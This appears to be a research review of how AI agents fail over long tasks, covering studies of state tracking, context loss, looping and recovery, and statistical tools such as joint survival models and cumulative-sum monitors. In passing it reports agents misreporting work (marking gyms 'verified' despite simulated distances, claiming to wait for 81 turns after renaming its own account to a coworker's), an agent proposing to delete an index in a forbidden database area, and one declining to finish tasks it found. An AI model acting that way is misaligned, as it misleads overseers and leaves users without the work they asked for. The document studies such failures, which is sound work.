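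One explanation for the shape adapts a model from the physics of magnets. In this model, each position in the answer is either right or wrong, and the prompt pulls every position towards being right. The positions also affect each other randomly, so some pairs help and others interfere. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of positions, from 45 pairs for 10 positions to 4,950 for 100. As answers get longer, the interference eventually outweighs the pull of the prompt.

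The model reproduces the general shape of the results, but mostly because it assumes that two positions affect each other just as strongly in a long answer as in a short one. The researchers point out that if the effect weakens with length in the way physicists normally assume, the model shows no abrupt collapse. They present the model as a description of the results and leave open what mechanism inside the network produces them.

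Splitting the Pauli task into parts and then joining them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway length from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash made many mistakes when joining the parts, which cancelled out much of the benefit.

### Which part of the work fails?

A single score for a long repetitive task can mix several kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separated them by scoring each part of the task on its own. Serval ran Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, 20 times on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to flag a duplicate instead.

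The running count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The hazard of an error in copying or adding stayed around 0.4% per step, but the hazard of an error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The rise in errors in the second half of the run need not mean the model was degrading. It was no worse late in the run at recognising a code it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 such duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Some of the extra errors came from codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, gaps that occurred only later in the run. The model also wrongly flagged new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. Serval's design cannot separate the possible causes of the rise, which include the number of steps taken, the length of the text and the number of codes to remember.

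When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs, while its copying and adding changed little. In another test, Serval added 10 to the model's count once, at around step 100, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. This failure was abrupt and lasting but limited to one part of the job, so someone checking only the sums would not notice it.

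*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) examines a long chain of dependent tool calls that computes a checksum. Every failure came from a single error that spread through the later steps. Most of these errors were in tracking the calculation, such as skipping a step, rather than in arithmetic.

### Lost and outdated information

An agent can lose information long before its context window is full. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnosed computer faults from system logs. Its program truncated about a third of tool results before the model saw them, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the window. This kind of loss doesn't grow over time, so on its own it would make an agent perform somewhat poorly throughout without causing a decline.

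Losses that grow with the run come from deleting old text or replacing it with a summary (compaction). *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compared failed cases with and without each kind of summary error. Repeating finished work was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary left out something critical, and committing to an unchecked action was 10.5 points more common when it distorted the goal or a constraint. These are associations, but they suggest that omissions mostly waste effort, which would look like gradual degradation, while distortions can lead straight to a wrong action.

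Agents also repeat themselves more on longer tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of its runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of its runs on tasks of eleven or more. Some agents looped because they were fetching information that compaction had removed, while others kept checking results they still had.

An agent can also fail to act on information that is still in its context window. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its record. Notes can go unused too, as in the simulated shops, where agents wrote notes and summaries that they rarely or never reread.

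Old information also does harm if the agent treats it as current. GPT-5.4, acting as the lender's finance chief, planned from the previous month's bank balance. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of always-on office agents that look for their own work, agents brought up 2,304 items that were already closed and treated 43% of them as still open. The redundant work didn't lower their scores on the graded tasks, so someone looking only at the scores would miss it.

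### An agent that stops checking

Some agents stop looking for new information. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with the task not started.

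Disengagement often does no immediate damage, but it keeps the agent from noticing damage from other causes. For example, the cash of the lender run by GPT-5.4 kept rising for two years after the agent had largely stopped using its tools. Similarly, if an agent sets up a shop well and then stops checking it, income may hold steady for weeks, until a supplier fails or demand shifts. The fall could then be slow or sudden, depending on what changed.

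An agent can also keep looking for tasks but stop completing them. In AutoBuddy, GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks it was supposed to find, the best result of any model, but it ranked seventh overall because it declined to finish many of them.

### Where runs break in different kinds of work

Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to measure how common different causes are. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and ran GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on them. In all four domains, as tasks got longer, the success rate held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and robots, and later for operating systems and databases. Like other curves of success against task length, these don't show whether individual runs failed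 suddenly.

One study sorted the causes of failure into seven types and used a language model to label failed runs with them. On a sample of 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's (κ = 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Two human experts agreed with each other less (κ = 0.61). Of all the labels, 72.5% were for problems that arise during the run, namely misreading the environment or the instructions, planning poorly, and building on earlier errors. The other 27.5% were for forgetting, limited memory, and false assumptions.

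These shares are rough at best. A run can have several causes, so the percentages depend on how the researchers counted them. The paper also gives 3,100 as both the total number of runs and the number of failed runs. Its main breakdown pools tasks of every length, so it does not support the paper's claim that planning and memory problems come to dominate as tasks get longer. None of the seven types covers disengagement, so a run in which the agent stopped checking would be counted under another type.

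### A slow error with a sudden result

An invented example shows how a slow cause can have a sudden effect. A shop starts each day with 60 boxes of tea, and one customer orders 20 boxes a day. The shop ships only complete orders. Each evening, the agent orders as many boxes as it sold that day. The supplier's deliveries are always two boxes short, but the delivery note lists 20, and the agent copies that number into its records without counting.

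| Day | Boxes in the agent's records | Boxes on the shelf | Boxes shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 11 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 21 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 18 | 0 |

The gap between the agent's records and the shelf grows by two boxes a day, but sales don't change for three weeks because the spare stock covers it. On day 22 the shelf holds 18 boxes, and the customer order fails. The agent has sold nothing, so it orders no new stock, and every later customer order fails as well. Sales collapse abruptly, although the gap had been growing steadily since the first delivery.

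The shipping rule determines how sudden the failure looks. If the shop could send part of an order, it would sell 18 boxes on day 22, 16 on day 23 and so on, reaching zero on day 31. The size of the error mostly determines when the first order fails. If the supplier sent only one box too few each day, the first failure would come on day 42 instead. In this example, the hazard is zero until the spare stock runs out and then jumps to 1.

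### What recovery requires

To recover, an agent must see evidence that its belief is wrong, act on it, and correct the belief wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 68 of the 95 failed runs they examined (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

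Agents noticed and responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error. In one system, a component detected loops and alerted the agents, who changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error after being reset.

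These numbers make recovery look rarer than it is, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that recovered fully would usually have succeeded, so its run would not be in the data. Even in this sample, human labellers had blamed an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did in 11 runs. In most of those runs, the agent had repaired the earlier mistake and failed because of a different one. The researchers have also not yet had people check a sample of the language model's annotations.

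Serval's tests of the running count avoid this selection problem because they include every run. After Serval changed the count by 10, no run corrected itself. When a message before each record gave the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

A single reminder was less reliable. In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record and gave one reminder after the first mistake. The count went wrong in 15 runs. Four recovered and stayed correct until the end, four recovered but later relapsed, one was correct only briefly, five never recovered, and one made its first mistake too late to judge. Some of the relapses may have been new mistakes, since the irrelevant text kept coming.

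In these tests, the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count. A shopkeeping agent usually has to find out the truth itself, as the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did when it noticed the date on a delivery email. If the tea shop agent had counted its stock on the morning of day 10, it would have found 42 boxes instead of 60 and could have ordered 18 extra. But unless it also stopped trusting the delivery notes, the shelf would have run short again about three weeks later.

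## How can declining output and time of failure be modelled together?

The tea shop sold 20 boxes a day until the order that failed, so the failure could not have been predicted from its sales, whereas the online shop run by Qwen3.5-Plus lost cash for four months before it went bankrupt. A joint model uses records from many runs to estimate how closely a marker, such as daily profit, is tied to the chance of failure. It can then update the forecast for a run from its latest readings. Medical statisticians use joint models for patients whose test results worsen before they die, and engineers use a related method for parts that wear out. Hardly anyone has applied either to AI agents, so most of the examples have to be invented.

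### Why not analyse them separately?

An analyst could fit a trend to daily profit and, separately, a survival curve to the dates of failure. But if profit and failure are related, the trend will be wrong, because there are no profit readings from a shop after it fails.

Suppose that half of a large group of shops earn a steady $20 a day, while the other half start at $20 and earn 25 cents less each day. A steady shop has a 0.2% chance of failing each day. An eroding shop starts with the same daily risk, but it rises to 0.9% by day 60, when the shop's profit is down to $5.

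| Day | Average profit if no shop ever failed | Average profit of shops still running | Eroding shops still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 | 100% |
| 50 | $13.75 | $14.06 | 82% |
| 100 | $7.50 | $11.67 | 41% |
| 150 | $1.25 | $18.26 | 4% |

The average among surviving shops falls for about three months, then rises almost to where it started, although no shop has recovered.

A mixed-effects model, which gives each run its own trend line, helps but still understates the decline. Runs that fail early leave few readings, and the model pulls poorly measured slopes towards the group average. *Bayesian joint modelling using semiparametric accelerated failure time approaches* (2026) measured this effect in simulated data with a known slope of −0.040. The separate trend model estimated −0.035, an eighth too shallow, while two kinds of joint model estimated −0.039 and −0.040.

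Noise causes a different error. One day's profit is the shop's underlying profit plus luck. Suppose underlying profit varies between running shops with a standard deviation of $5, and luck has the same standard deviation. A shop whose profit is $10 below average on one day then typically has an underlying profit only $5 below average. An analyst who relates failures directly to daily profit will find a link about half as strong as the link between failures and underlying profit.

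Cekic, Aichele and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Tutorial for Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data in R* that fitting the trends first and then using them to predict failure adds bias and wastes information. The second step treats the fitted trends as exact, so any error in them carries over into the predictions of failure.

### The joint model

The basic version has one equation for the readings and one for the hazard. For run i on day t,

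yᵢ(t) = mᵢ(t) + error,

mᵢ(t) = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t,

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α × mᵢ(t)).

Here yᵢ(t) is the reading of the marker and mᵢ(t) is its underlying level. The average run starts at β₀ and changes by β₁ a day, and b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are run i's departures from that average. In the model, these departures follow a normal distribution. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard when a run's underlying profit is zero. It can change with time, so it could account for an event that affects all runs, such as the downturn in the lending simulation. The hazard is now a rate per day in continuous time, which is almost the same as the daily chance of failure when that chance is small.

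The two parts share mᵢ(t), so a run's failure depends on its underlying profit rather than on one lucky or unlucky day. The invented shops follow this hazard formula with α = −0.10 and a baseline hazard of about 1.5% a day.

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the parameter values that make the observed records most probable. Suppose run i has n readings, and the last day of observation is T. Let δ be 1 if the run failed on that day and 0 if it was censored. Writing b for the run's pair of departures, the probability of its whole record, or likelihood, is

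Lᵢ = ∫ p(y₁ | b) × … × p(yₙ | b) × h(T)^δ × S(T) × p(b) db,

where S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(s) ds) is the chance of surviving to day T.

To calculate the likelihood of one run's data, we average over all the trend lines the run could have had. For each line, we multiply the probabilities of the readings given that line by the chance of surviving to day T and, if the run failed, by the hazard on that day. We weight each result by how common the line is among runs, then add up the weighted results. Multiplying these totals across runs gives the likelihood of the full dataset. *The R Package JMbayes for Fitting Joint Models* (Rizopoulos, 2014) takes a Bayesian approach, combining this likelihood with prior assumptions about the parameters.

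The failure date therefore helps to estimate the slope. If one of the invented shops fails on day 40, the failure alone makes the odds that it was eroding about 2.6 times as high, even if its readings are too noisy to show a trend. The separate trend model does not use that information.

The formula assumes that a run's readings and its failure time are unrelated once its trend line is known. Agents might break this assumption, because a reading could itself cause the failure. For example, an agent might read one bad day's figures, decide its business is doomed and stop working.

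### How to interpret α

Each extra dollar of underlying profit multiplies the hazard by exp(α). With α = −0.10, a fall from $20 to $5 multiplies it by exp(−0.10 × −15) = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. For the invented shops, the hazard rises from 0.2% to 0.9% a day. A shop that stayed at $20 would have an 82% chance of lasting 100 days, and one that stayed at $5 would have a 41% chance. If α were −0.01, the same fall in profit would raise the hazard by only 16%.

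When α is near zero, failures are about as common among profitable shops as among poor ones, so profit does not help predict failure. When α is far below zero, low profit usually comes before failure. It can be wrong to infer abrupt collapse from the first case or gradual degradation from the second.

A negative α shows that profit was low before the terminal event, but it doesn't show whether the agent declined slowly. An agent that stops working on its first day can produce a strongly negative α, because profit is low for most of the run and bankruptcy follows months later, even though the agent failed in a single step. To find out whether the decline was slow, an analyst has to look at how profit changed over each run, and a straight line cannot show a sudden drop. Rizopoulos uses flexible curves in his medical example because many patients' readings didn't follow straight lines.

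An α near zero may reflect a poor choice of marker. At the lender run by GPT-5.4, cash kept rising long after the agent had almost stopped using its tools, so a count of tool calls might have given an earlier warning.

The size of α also depends on the marker's units. An α of −0.10 per dollar matters little if the shops still running differ by 50 cents and a lot if they differ by $20. To compare markers, an analyst can multiply each marker's α by its standard deviation.

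### Other links between output and failure

A shop earning $10 a day on the way up is in a different position from one earning $10 on the way down, but the basic model gives them the same hazard. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos (2026), in *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, describe a version that adds the rate of change:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α₁ × mᵢ(t) + α₂ × mᵢ′(t)).

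If α₂ were −2, a shop losing 25 cents of daily profit each day would have exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times the hazard of a steady shop with the same profit. Other versions use the change or the average level over a fixed period. A 30-day average might suit a shop that can survive a bad week but not a bad month.

The shared-random-effects version links the hazard to the run's departures from the average:

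hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α₀ × b₀ᵢ + α₁ × b₁ᵢ).

These departures never change during a run, so a shop with an unusually steep decline has a raised hazard from the first day, before its profit has fallen. This version would suit a run with a flaw from the start, such as the Qwen3.5-Plus shop that bought too much stock in January. The basic version fits better if low profit itself raises the hazard. Comparing the fit of the two versions would give some evidence about which explanation is right, though they often make similar predictions.

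A marker may also become erratic before its average falls. In *A Joint Model for Individual Mean and Within-Subject Variability*, Li, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2023) gave each person's readings their own variance and linked that variance to the hazard. In a study of 6,814 adults, they found strong associations between variable blood pressure and later cardiovascular disease. A version for agents could test whether irregular activity, like o3-mini's idle stretches in the vending simulation, predicts failure better than average profit does.

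The same model gives each kind of failure its own hazard and its own α. This matters for agents because bankruptcies and meltdowns may have different causes. If profit strongly predicts bankruptcy but doesn't predict meltdown, a single α fitted to both would be too weak for bankruptcy and too strong for meltdown.

Some joint models sort runs into a few hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern of output over time and its own risk of failure. Such models might suit agents if *The Horizon Gap* is right that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly.

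### Updating the forecast for one run

A fitted joint model can also forecast how long a particular run will last, and the forecast changes as readings arrive. The arithmetic is simple for the invented shops because there are only two kinds. An observer who doesn't know which kind a shop is starts with even odds. Suppose the observer gets a reading every 20 days, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of $5.

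| Day | Reading | Expected if steady | Expected if eroding | Probability that it is eroding | Chance of failing within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $20 | $20 | 50% | 7% |
| 20 | $18 | $20 | $15 | 47% | 10% |
| 40 | $13 | $20 | $10 | 66% | 16% |
| 60 | $8 | $20 | $5 | 96% | 32% |

A reading closer to the eroding line than to the steady line raises the odds that the shop is eroding. On day 60, the reading of $8 is $12 from the steady line and $3 from the eroding one, which multiplies the odds by exp((12² − 3²)/(2 × 5²)), or about 15. The shop's survival to each reading lowers the odds slightly, because eroding shops are more likely to have failed by then. Survival over the first 60 days multiplies the odds by 0.85.

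The forecast rises between day 0 and day 20, even though the shop has become slightly less likely to be eroding, because an eroding shop is more likely to fail in the next 30 days than it was in the first 30. A reading of $19 on day 60 would have reduced the 30-day forecast to about 7%.

Real runs have a continuous range of intercepts and slopes, not just two known slopes, so a full joint model updates probabilities over that range, usually by simulation. It must also assume that each run will continue along its fitted line. When most readings come from early in follow-up, the later part of that line would be guesswork, so Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos suggest fixing the marker's contribution at a chosen time.

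### Failure as reaching a limit

Engineers often treat failure as the moment when wear reaches a fixed level. For example, if a light is considered dead at half its original brightness, engineers can measure how fast lights dim and estimate when they will fail without waiting for them to do so. *The use of degredation measures in assessing reliability* (Lu, 1992) developed methods of this kind for products so reliable that few or none fail during a test. *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods* (Lu, Meeker and Escobar, 1996) found that, except in extreme cases, measurements of degradation gave more precise estimates than failure times alone.

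There are two common ways to describe the path to the limit. In Lu and Meeker's growth-curve models (1993), each unit follows its own smooth path, and measurement noise scatters the readings around it. In *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, Lee and Whitmore (2006) review models in which the path itself moves randomly. They list inventory depletion and the survival of a new business among the uses of their approach.

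A shop's bank balance behaves like a random path, because the money lost on a bad day is still missing the next day. Daily profit may behave more like a smooth path with noise, since one unlucky day does little to predict the next.

Suppose a shop has $500, loses an average of $5 a day, and has daily results that vary with a standard deviation of $20. The average time to bankruptcy is 500/5 = 100 days. After 100 days, random variation has moved the total up or down by about 20 × √100 = $200. The shop loses $200 in 40 days on average, so the standard deviation of the time to bankruptcy is 40 days. The exact distribution is inverse Gaussian, with a median of about 93 days and a long tail of shops that survive much longer than average.

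A profitable shop may never reach the limit. With the same $500 and the same daily variation, a shop that makes $1 a day on average has an 8% chance of ever going bankrupt (exp(−2 × 500 × 1/400)). A censored run of such a shop might never have ended in failure, whereas a model with a constant hazard implies that every run eventually fails.

Failure times alone cannot determine the size of these quantities. A shop with $250 that loses $2.50 a day, with a standard deviation of $10, has exactly the same distribution of bankruptcy dates as the $500 shop. Readings of the balance would distinguish the two. When the real condition cannot be measured, a marker can be used instead. Lee and Whitmore describe a study of AIDS patients that modelled health as a hidden random path ending in death, with counts of CD4 immune cells as the marker. An agent's grasp of its business could be modelled as the hidden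 path, with profit as the marker.

### Adding sudden collapse

An agent may also collapse while it still has money. To handle several causes of failure, Lee and Whitmore give each its own failure time, and the earliest one ends the run. Adding a 0.5% chance of collapse each day, whatever the bank balance, gives a model with both slow bankruptcies and sudden collapses.

Let p(x) be the chance that a shop with x dollars goes bankrupt before it collapses. To lose $500, the shop must lose $200 and then another $300, and the risk of collapse is the same at every stage. So p(500) = p(200) × p(300), and the same holds for any other split. Therefore p(x) = exp(−c × x) for some number c.

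To find c, consider one day. The shop must avoid collapse, with probability 0.995, and then reach bankruptcy from its new balance. Its balance changes by a normally distributed amount with mean −5 and variance 20² = 400, so exp(−c × change) averages exp(5c + 200c²). The chance before and after the day must match:

1 = 0.995 × exp(5c + 200c²).

Taking logarithms gives 200c² + 5c ≈ 0.005, so

c = (−5 + √(25 + 4))/400 ≈ 0.00096.

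The chance of bankruptcy before collapse is therefore exp(−500 × 0.00096), or about 62%, and the chance of collapse first is 38%. This calculation ignores the small amount by which the balance overshoots zero on the last day. A rough check gives nearly the same answer, since a shop certain to go bankrupt on day 100 would avoid collapse until then with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

The split is sensitive to the daily risk of collapse:

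| Daily chance of collapse | Runs ending in bankruptcy | Runs ending in collapse | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 94 days |
| 0.5% | 62% | 38% | 76 days |
| 1% | 39% | 61% | 61 days |
| 2% | 17% | 83% | 41 days |

At a daily risk of collapse of 0.5%, the collapses happen on day 50 on average and the bankruptcies on day 93. A chart would show sudden failures clustering early and slow ones late, even though the risk of collapse never changed, because many of the shops that would have collapsed later had already gone bankrupt. Many of the shops that would have gone bankrupt late had already collapsed, so the observed bankruptcies come a week earlier on average than they would without collapses.

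The constant risk is an assumption. If an agent's chance of melting down grew as its balance shrank, collapses would cluster late in the run and the balance would help predict them. Fitting a joint model with a separate α for collapses could test this.

### What researchers have fitted to agents

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a joint model fitted to runs of AI agents. Two studies come close, but one recorded failure times without a marker, and the other tracked a marker but had almost no failures.

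*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* models the time of failure in an imitation of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed gratification. At each of 20 steps, an agent can take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait and receive two at the end. The study ran 84,540 trials with eight language models and fitted the hazard with a formula that gives each step its own baseline and adds effects for the experimental conditions:

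log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + β × conditions.

In this formula αₜ is the baseline for step t, unlike the α that links a marker to the hazard.

Instructing an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by 8.65. Requiring it to question itself before deciding raised the odds by 10%. Letting it see what other agents were doing made no clear difference. Some language models failed mostly at the start, some had a nearly constant low risk, and others had peaks in risk both early and late.

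About 6% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step, and about 18% took it at some point. The study also reports a median failure at about step 17, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Agents waited 16.5 steps on average, and the 82% that lasted all 20 steps account for nearly all of that average, so most failures must have come early.

The researchers looked for changes in the agents' reasoning. Agents that gave in early contradicted themselves in 0.8% of their final explanations, and agents that gave in late did so in 2.8%. However, the researchers analysed this text only at the moment of failure, so these figures compare different runs and do not show whether any one agent became less consistent. To use contradictions as a marker in a joint model, they would need to score the text at every step, including in the runs that never failed.

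The other study, *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), tracks a marker and forecasts its course. It combines 20 signals, such as response times, error patterns and output consistency, into a "Trust Margin" score from 0 to 100. Liu, who works at Shanghai Qijing Digital Technology, tested the system for 15 days on six agent setups and forecast the score eight hours ahead. The best forecasting method was off by 1.2 points on average and predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time.

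Those results are weaker than they seem. Liu also reports that the score fell over the following eight hours in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have done just as well. The test's 380,227 forecasts covered only two episodes of degradation, and in one of them four or five of the six setups (the paper gives both numbers) declined at almost the same time. Two episodes are far too few to estimate how the score relates to the chance of failure.

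Liu proposes a link between declining output and failure, a "failure boundary" below which an agent system cannot recover by itself, even after the original cause is gone. This boundary resembles engineers' threshold models, and Liu presents it as a hypothesis for future experiments.

### How many failures does a fit need?

The number of failures limits a joint model more than the number of runs does, because censored runs say little about what causes failure. A standard formula, due to Schoenfeld, gives the number needed to detect a link. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival*, a cancer study, used it to compare two equal groups of patients, one with an expected hazard 2.5 times the other's:

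d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.5 × 0.5 × (ln 2.5)²) ≈ 37 deaths.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a continuous marker, the two factors of 0.5 are replaced by the marker's variance, so d = 7.84/(SD × α)². If underlying profit varies between running shops with a standard deviation of $5, the formula gives these numbers:

| α per dollar of daily profit | Effect on the hazard of a $5 fall in profit | Failures needed |
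|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | × 2.72 | 8 |
| −0.10 | × 1.65 | 32 |
| −0.05 | × 1.28 | 126 |
| −0.02 | × 1.11 | 784 |

*Remote monitoring of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis using wearable sensors* reached a similar figure for patients with motor neurone disease. It calculated that 30 deaths would give a 92% chance of detecting the link between disability score and risk of death, assuming that each extra point on the disability scale cut the hazard of death by 12% and that scores had a standard deviation of 5.

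These figures assume that the underlying marker is known exactly. If each run supplied only one reading, with an error as large as the real differences between shops, the number of failures needed would roughly double. More readings per run make this increase smaller. *Sample size formula for joint modelling of longitudinal and time-to-event data* (Powney, Williamson and Kolamunnage-Dona, 2013) extends Schoenfeld's method to account for the number of readings.

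Detecting a link between the marker and the hazard is also easier than fitting the whole hazard model. Rizopoulos cites a rule of thumb that a hazard model should have one parameter for every 10 to 20 events. His example study recorded 169 deaths or transplants among 312 patients with a liver disease, enough for about 8 to 17 parameters. The 90 online-shop runs had ten bankruptcies, enough for one parameter at most. By Schoenfeld's formula, ten failures are enough to detect a link reliably only if a one-standard-deviation fall in the marker multiplies the hazard by at least about 2.4.

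The estimated trend can be badly off when there are few runs. *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and the dropout process* tested a joint model on simulated patients whose marker fell by 0.25 per unit of time. With 100 patients, the estimated trend was too high by about 0.2, so the model missed most of the decline. With 500 patients, the bias almost disappeared. In *Joint modelling of time-dependent biomarker variability and time-to-event outcomes, a two-step approach* (2026), the calculations for 100 simulated subjects often did not converge within 30 minutes. The basic joint model is simpler than the ones in these studies and might need fewer runs, but 90 shops would still be a small sample.

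The lending simulation has more failures. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, 42 of 50 runs went bankrupt, which would be enough to estimate two to four parameters. But those runs come from ten language models, and giving each its own baseline hazard would require far more parameters. Bankruptcy there means cash below zero, so a threshold model would also describe it more directly than a joint model with cash as the marker.

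Unlike doctors, agent researchers can repeat the same run as often as they can afford. At the online shops' overall failure rate of 11%, collecting 32 bankruptcies would take about 290 runs. If Qwen3.5-Plus kept failing in four out of five runs, 40 runs would be enough, though the results would apply only to that language model in that simulation.

Threshold models can be fitted with fewer observed failures when the limit is known. If researchers spent 50 days watching ten of the shops that lose $5 a day, more likely than not none would go bankrupt. The 500 daily results would still put the average loss at $5 give or take about $1.80, which places the average bankruptcy between roughly day 74 and day 154. The shops' balances can't be used to estimate the risk of sudden collapse, because in this model that risk does not depend on money. Estimating it requires runs that collapse, and with ten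 collapses the standard error would still be about a third of the estimate.

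## What should a monitor watch for under each pattern?

A joint model can forecast the failure of an individual run, but fitting one requires records of dozens of failures, which few operators have. Simpler alarms need only a record of normal work. An alarm for slow decline has to add up small shortfalls over many days, while an alarm for collapse has to respond to a handful of events because there is no time to gather more. Checks that compare the agent's beliefs with the facts can warn of both, sometimes long before the business loses money.

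### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose a shop earns $20 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and its average then falls to $15. No single day gives the change away, because a healthy shop earns $15 or less on about three days in ten. A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running total of the shortfalls:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + (target − profit today) − allowance).

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. Statisticians usually express the allowance and the limit in standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations ($2.50) and a limit of 5 ($50), a healthy shop's total tends to shrink by $2.50 a day, so it stays near zero. The drop to $15 is a lasting fall of 0.5 standard deviations. After it, the total grows by $2.50 a day on average and reaches $50 after about 20 days.

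Factories have used such alarms since the 1950s. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, an allowance of half the drop gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. For an allowance a and a limit L, the average number of days until the alarm sounds is approximately

(exp(2a(L + 1.166)) − 2a(L + 1.166) − 1) / (2a²).

With a = 0.25 and L = 5, a healthy shop sets off a false alarm every 142 days on average. To find the delay after a drop, we subtract the size of the drop from a, which gives −0.25 and a delay of 17 days. This is a little shorter than the 20 days from the simple calculation, mainly because the total cannot fall below zero, so a few good days early on do not delay the alarm as much.

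| Limit | Average days between false alarms | Average days to catch a drop of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.34 | 50 | 11 |
| 4.42 | 100 | 15 |
| 5.00 | 142 | 17 |
| 5.60 | 200 | 19 |
| 7.27 | 500 | 26 |
| 8.59 | 1,000 | 31 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 8.59 makes false alarms seven times rarer and adds 14 days to the delay. At a loss of $5 a day, the extra delay costs the shop about $70 per decline. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often declines happen and what it costs to investigate a false alarm.

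A cumulative sum detects small drops much sooner than a rule that checks each day separately. If the rule triggers an alarm whenever a day's profit falls more than three standard deviations below normal, a healthy shop triggers a false alarm about once in 741 days, and a shop earning $15 a day triggers one after about 161 days on average. A cumulative sum with the same false alarm rate detects the second shop's decline after about 29 days.

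The alarm also detects a steady decline in profit. If a shop's average falls by 25 cents every day, the shortfall exceeds the $2.50 allowance after ten days, and the total reaches $50 around day 30, when the shop earns $12.50 a day. The last day the total was zero shows roughly when the trouble began. In Bourazas's worked example, the average shifts at the 11th reading and the alarm sounds at the 13th, but the start estimated from the last zero is the 8th.

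### When the alarm misleads

All these figures assume that one day's random variation is independent of the next day's. This is rarely true for shops, since a rainy week or a holiday affects several days in a row. Bourazas reports that an alarm designed to sound falsely every 200 readings does so every 38 if the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and apply the alarm to the prediction errors. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring language models, where the relevant change may be in how each output depends on the earlier ones.

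If an operator sets the alarm's target from the agent's first few weeks, the alarm can detect only a departure from those weeks. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, gave discounts throughout, so a target based on its early results would have made the losses look normal. An operator can avoid this by basing the target on a budget, or on the results of a simple fixed rule running in the same market, like the one in CEO Arena.

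### Do the alarms work on language models?

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested cumulative sums on 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately inserted faults. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, including its text, tool choice and duration. It then adds up how far each step differs from the prediction.

Adding up evidence across steps helped mainly when a failure took time to unfold. Dubey compared a monitor that does this with a simpler one that judges each step on its own. The cumulative monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher for runs that lasted at most three steps after the fault and 40 points higher for runs that lasted nine or more. In a set of 771 failed runs from another research group, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and neither monitor caught any of those. Only 53 runs lasted nine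 or more steps after the fault, and the cumulative monitor caught about half of them.

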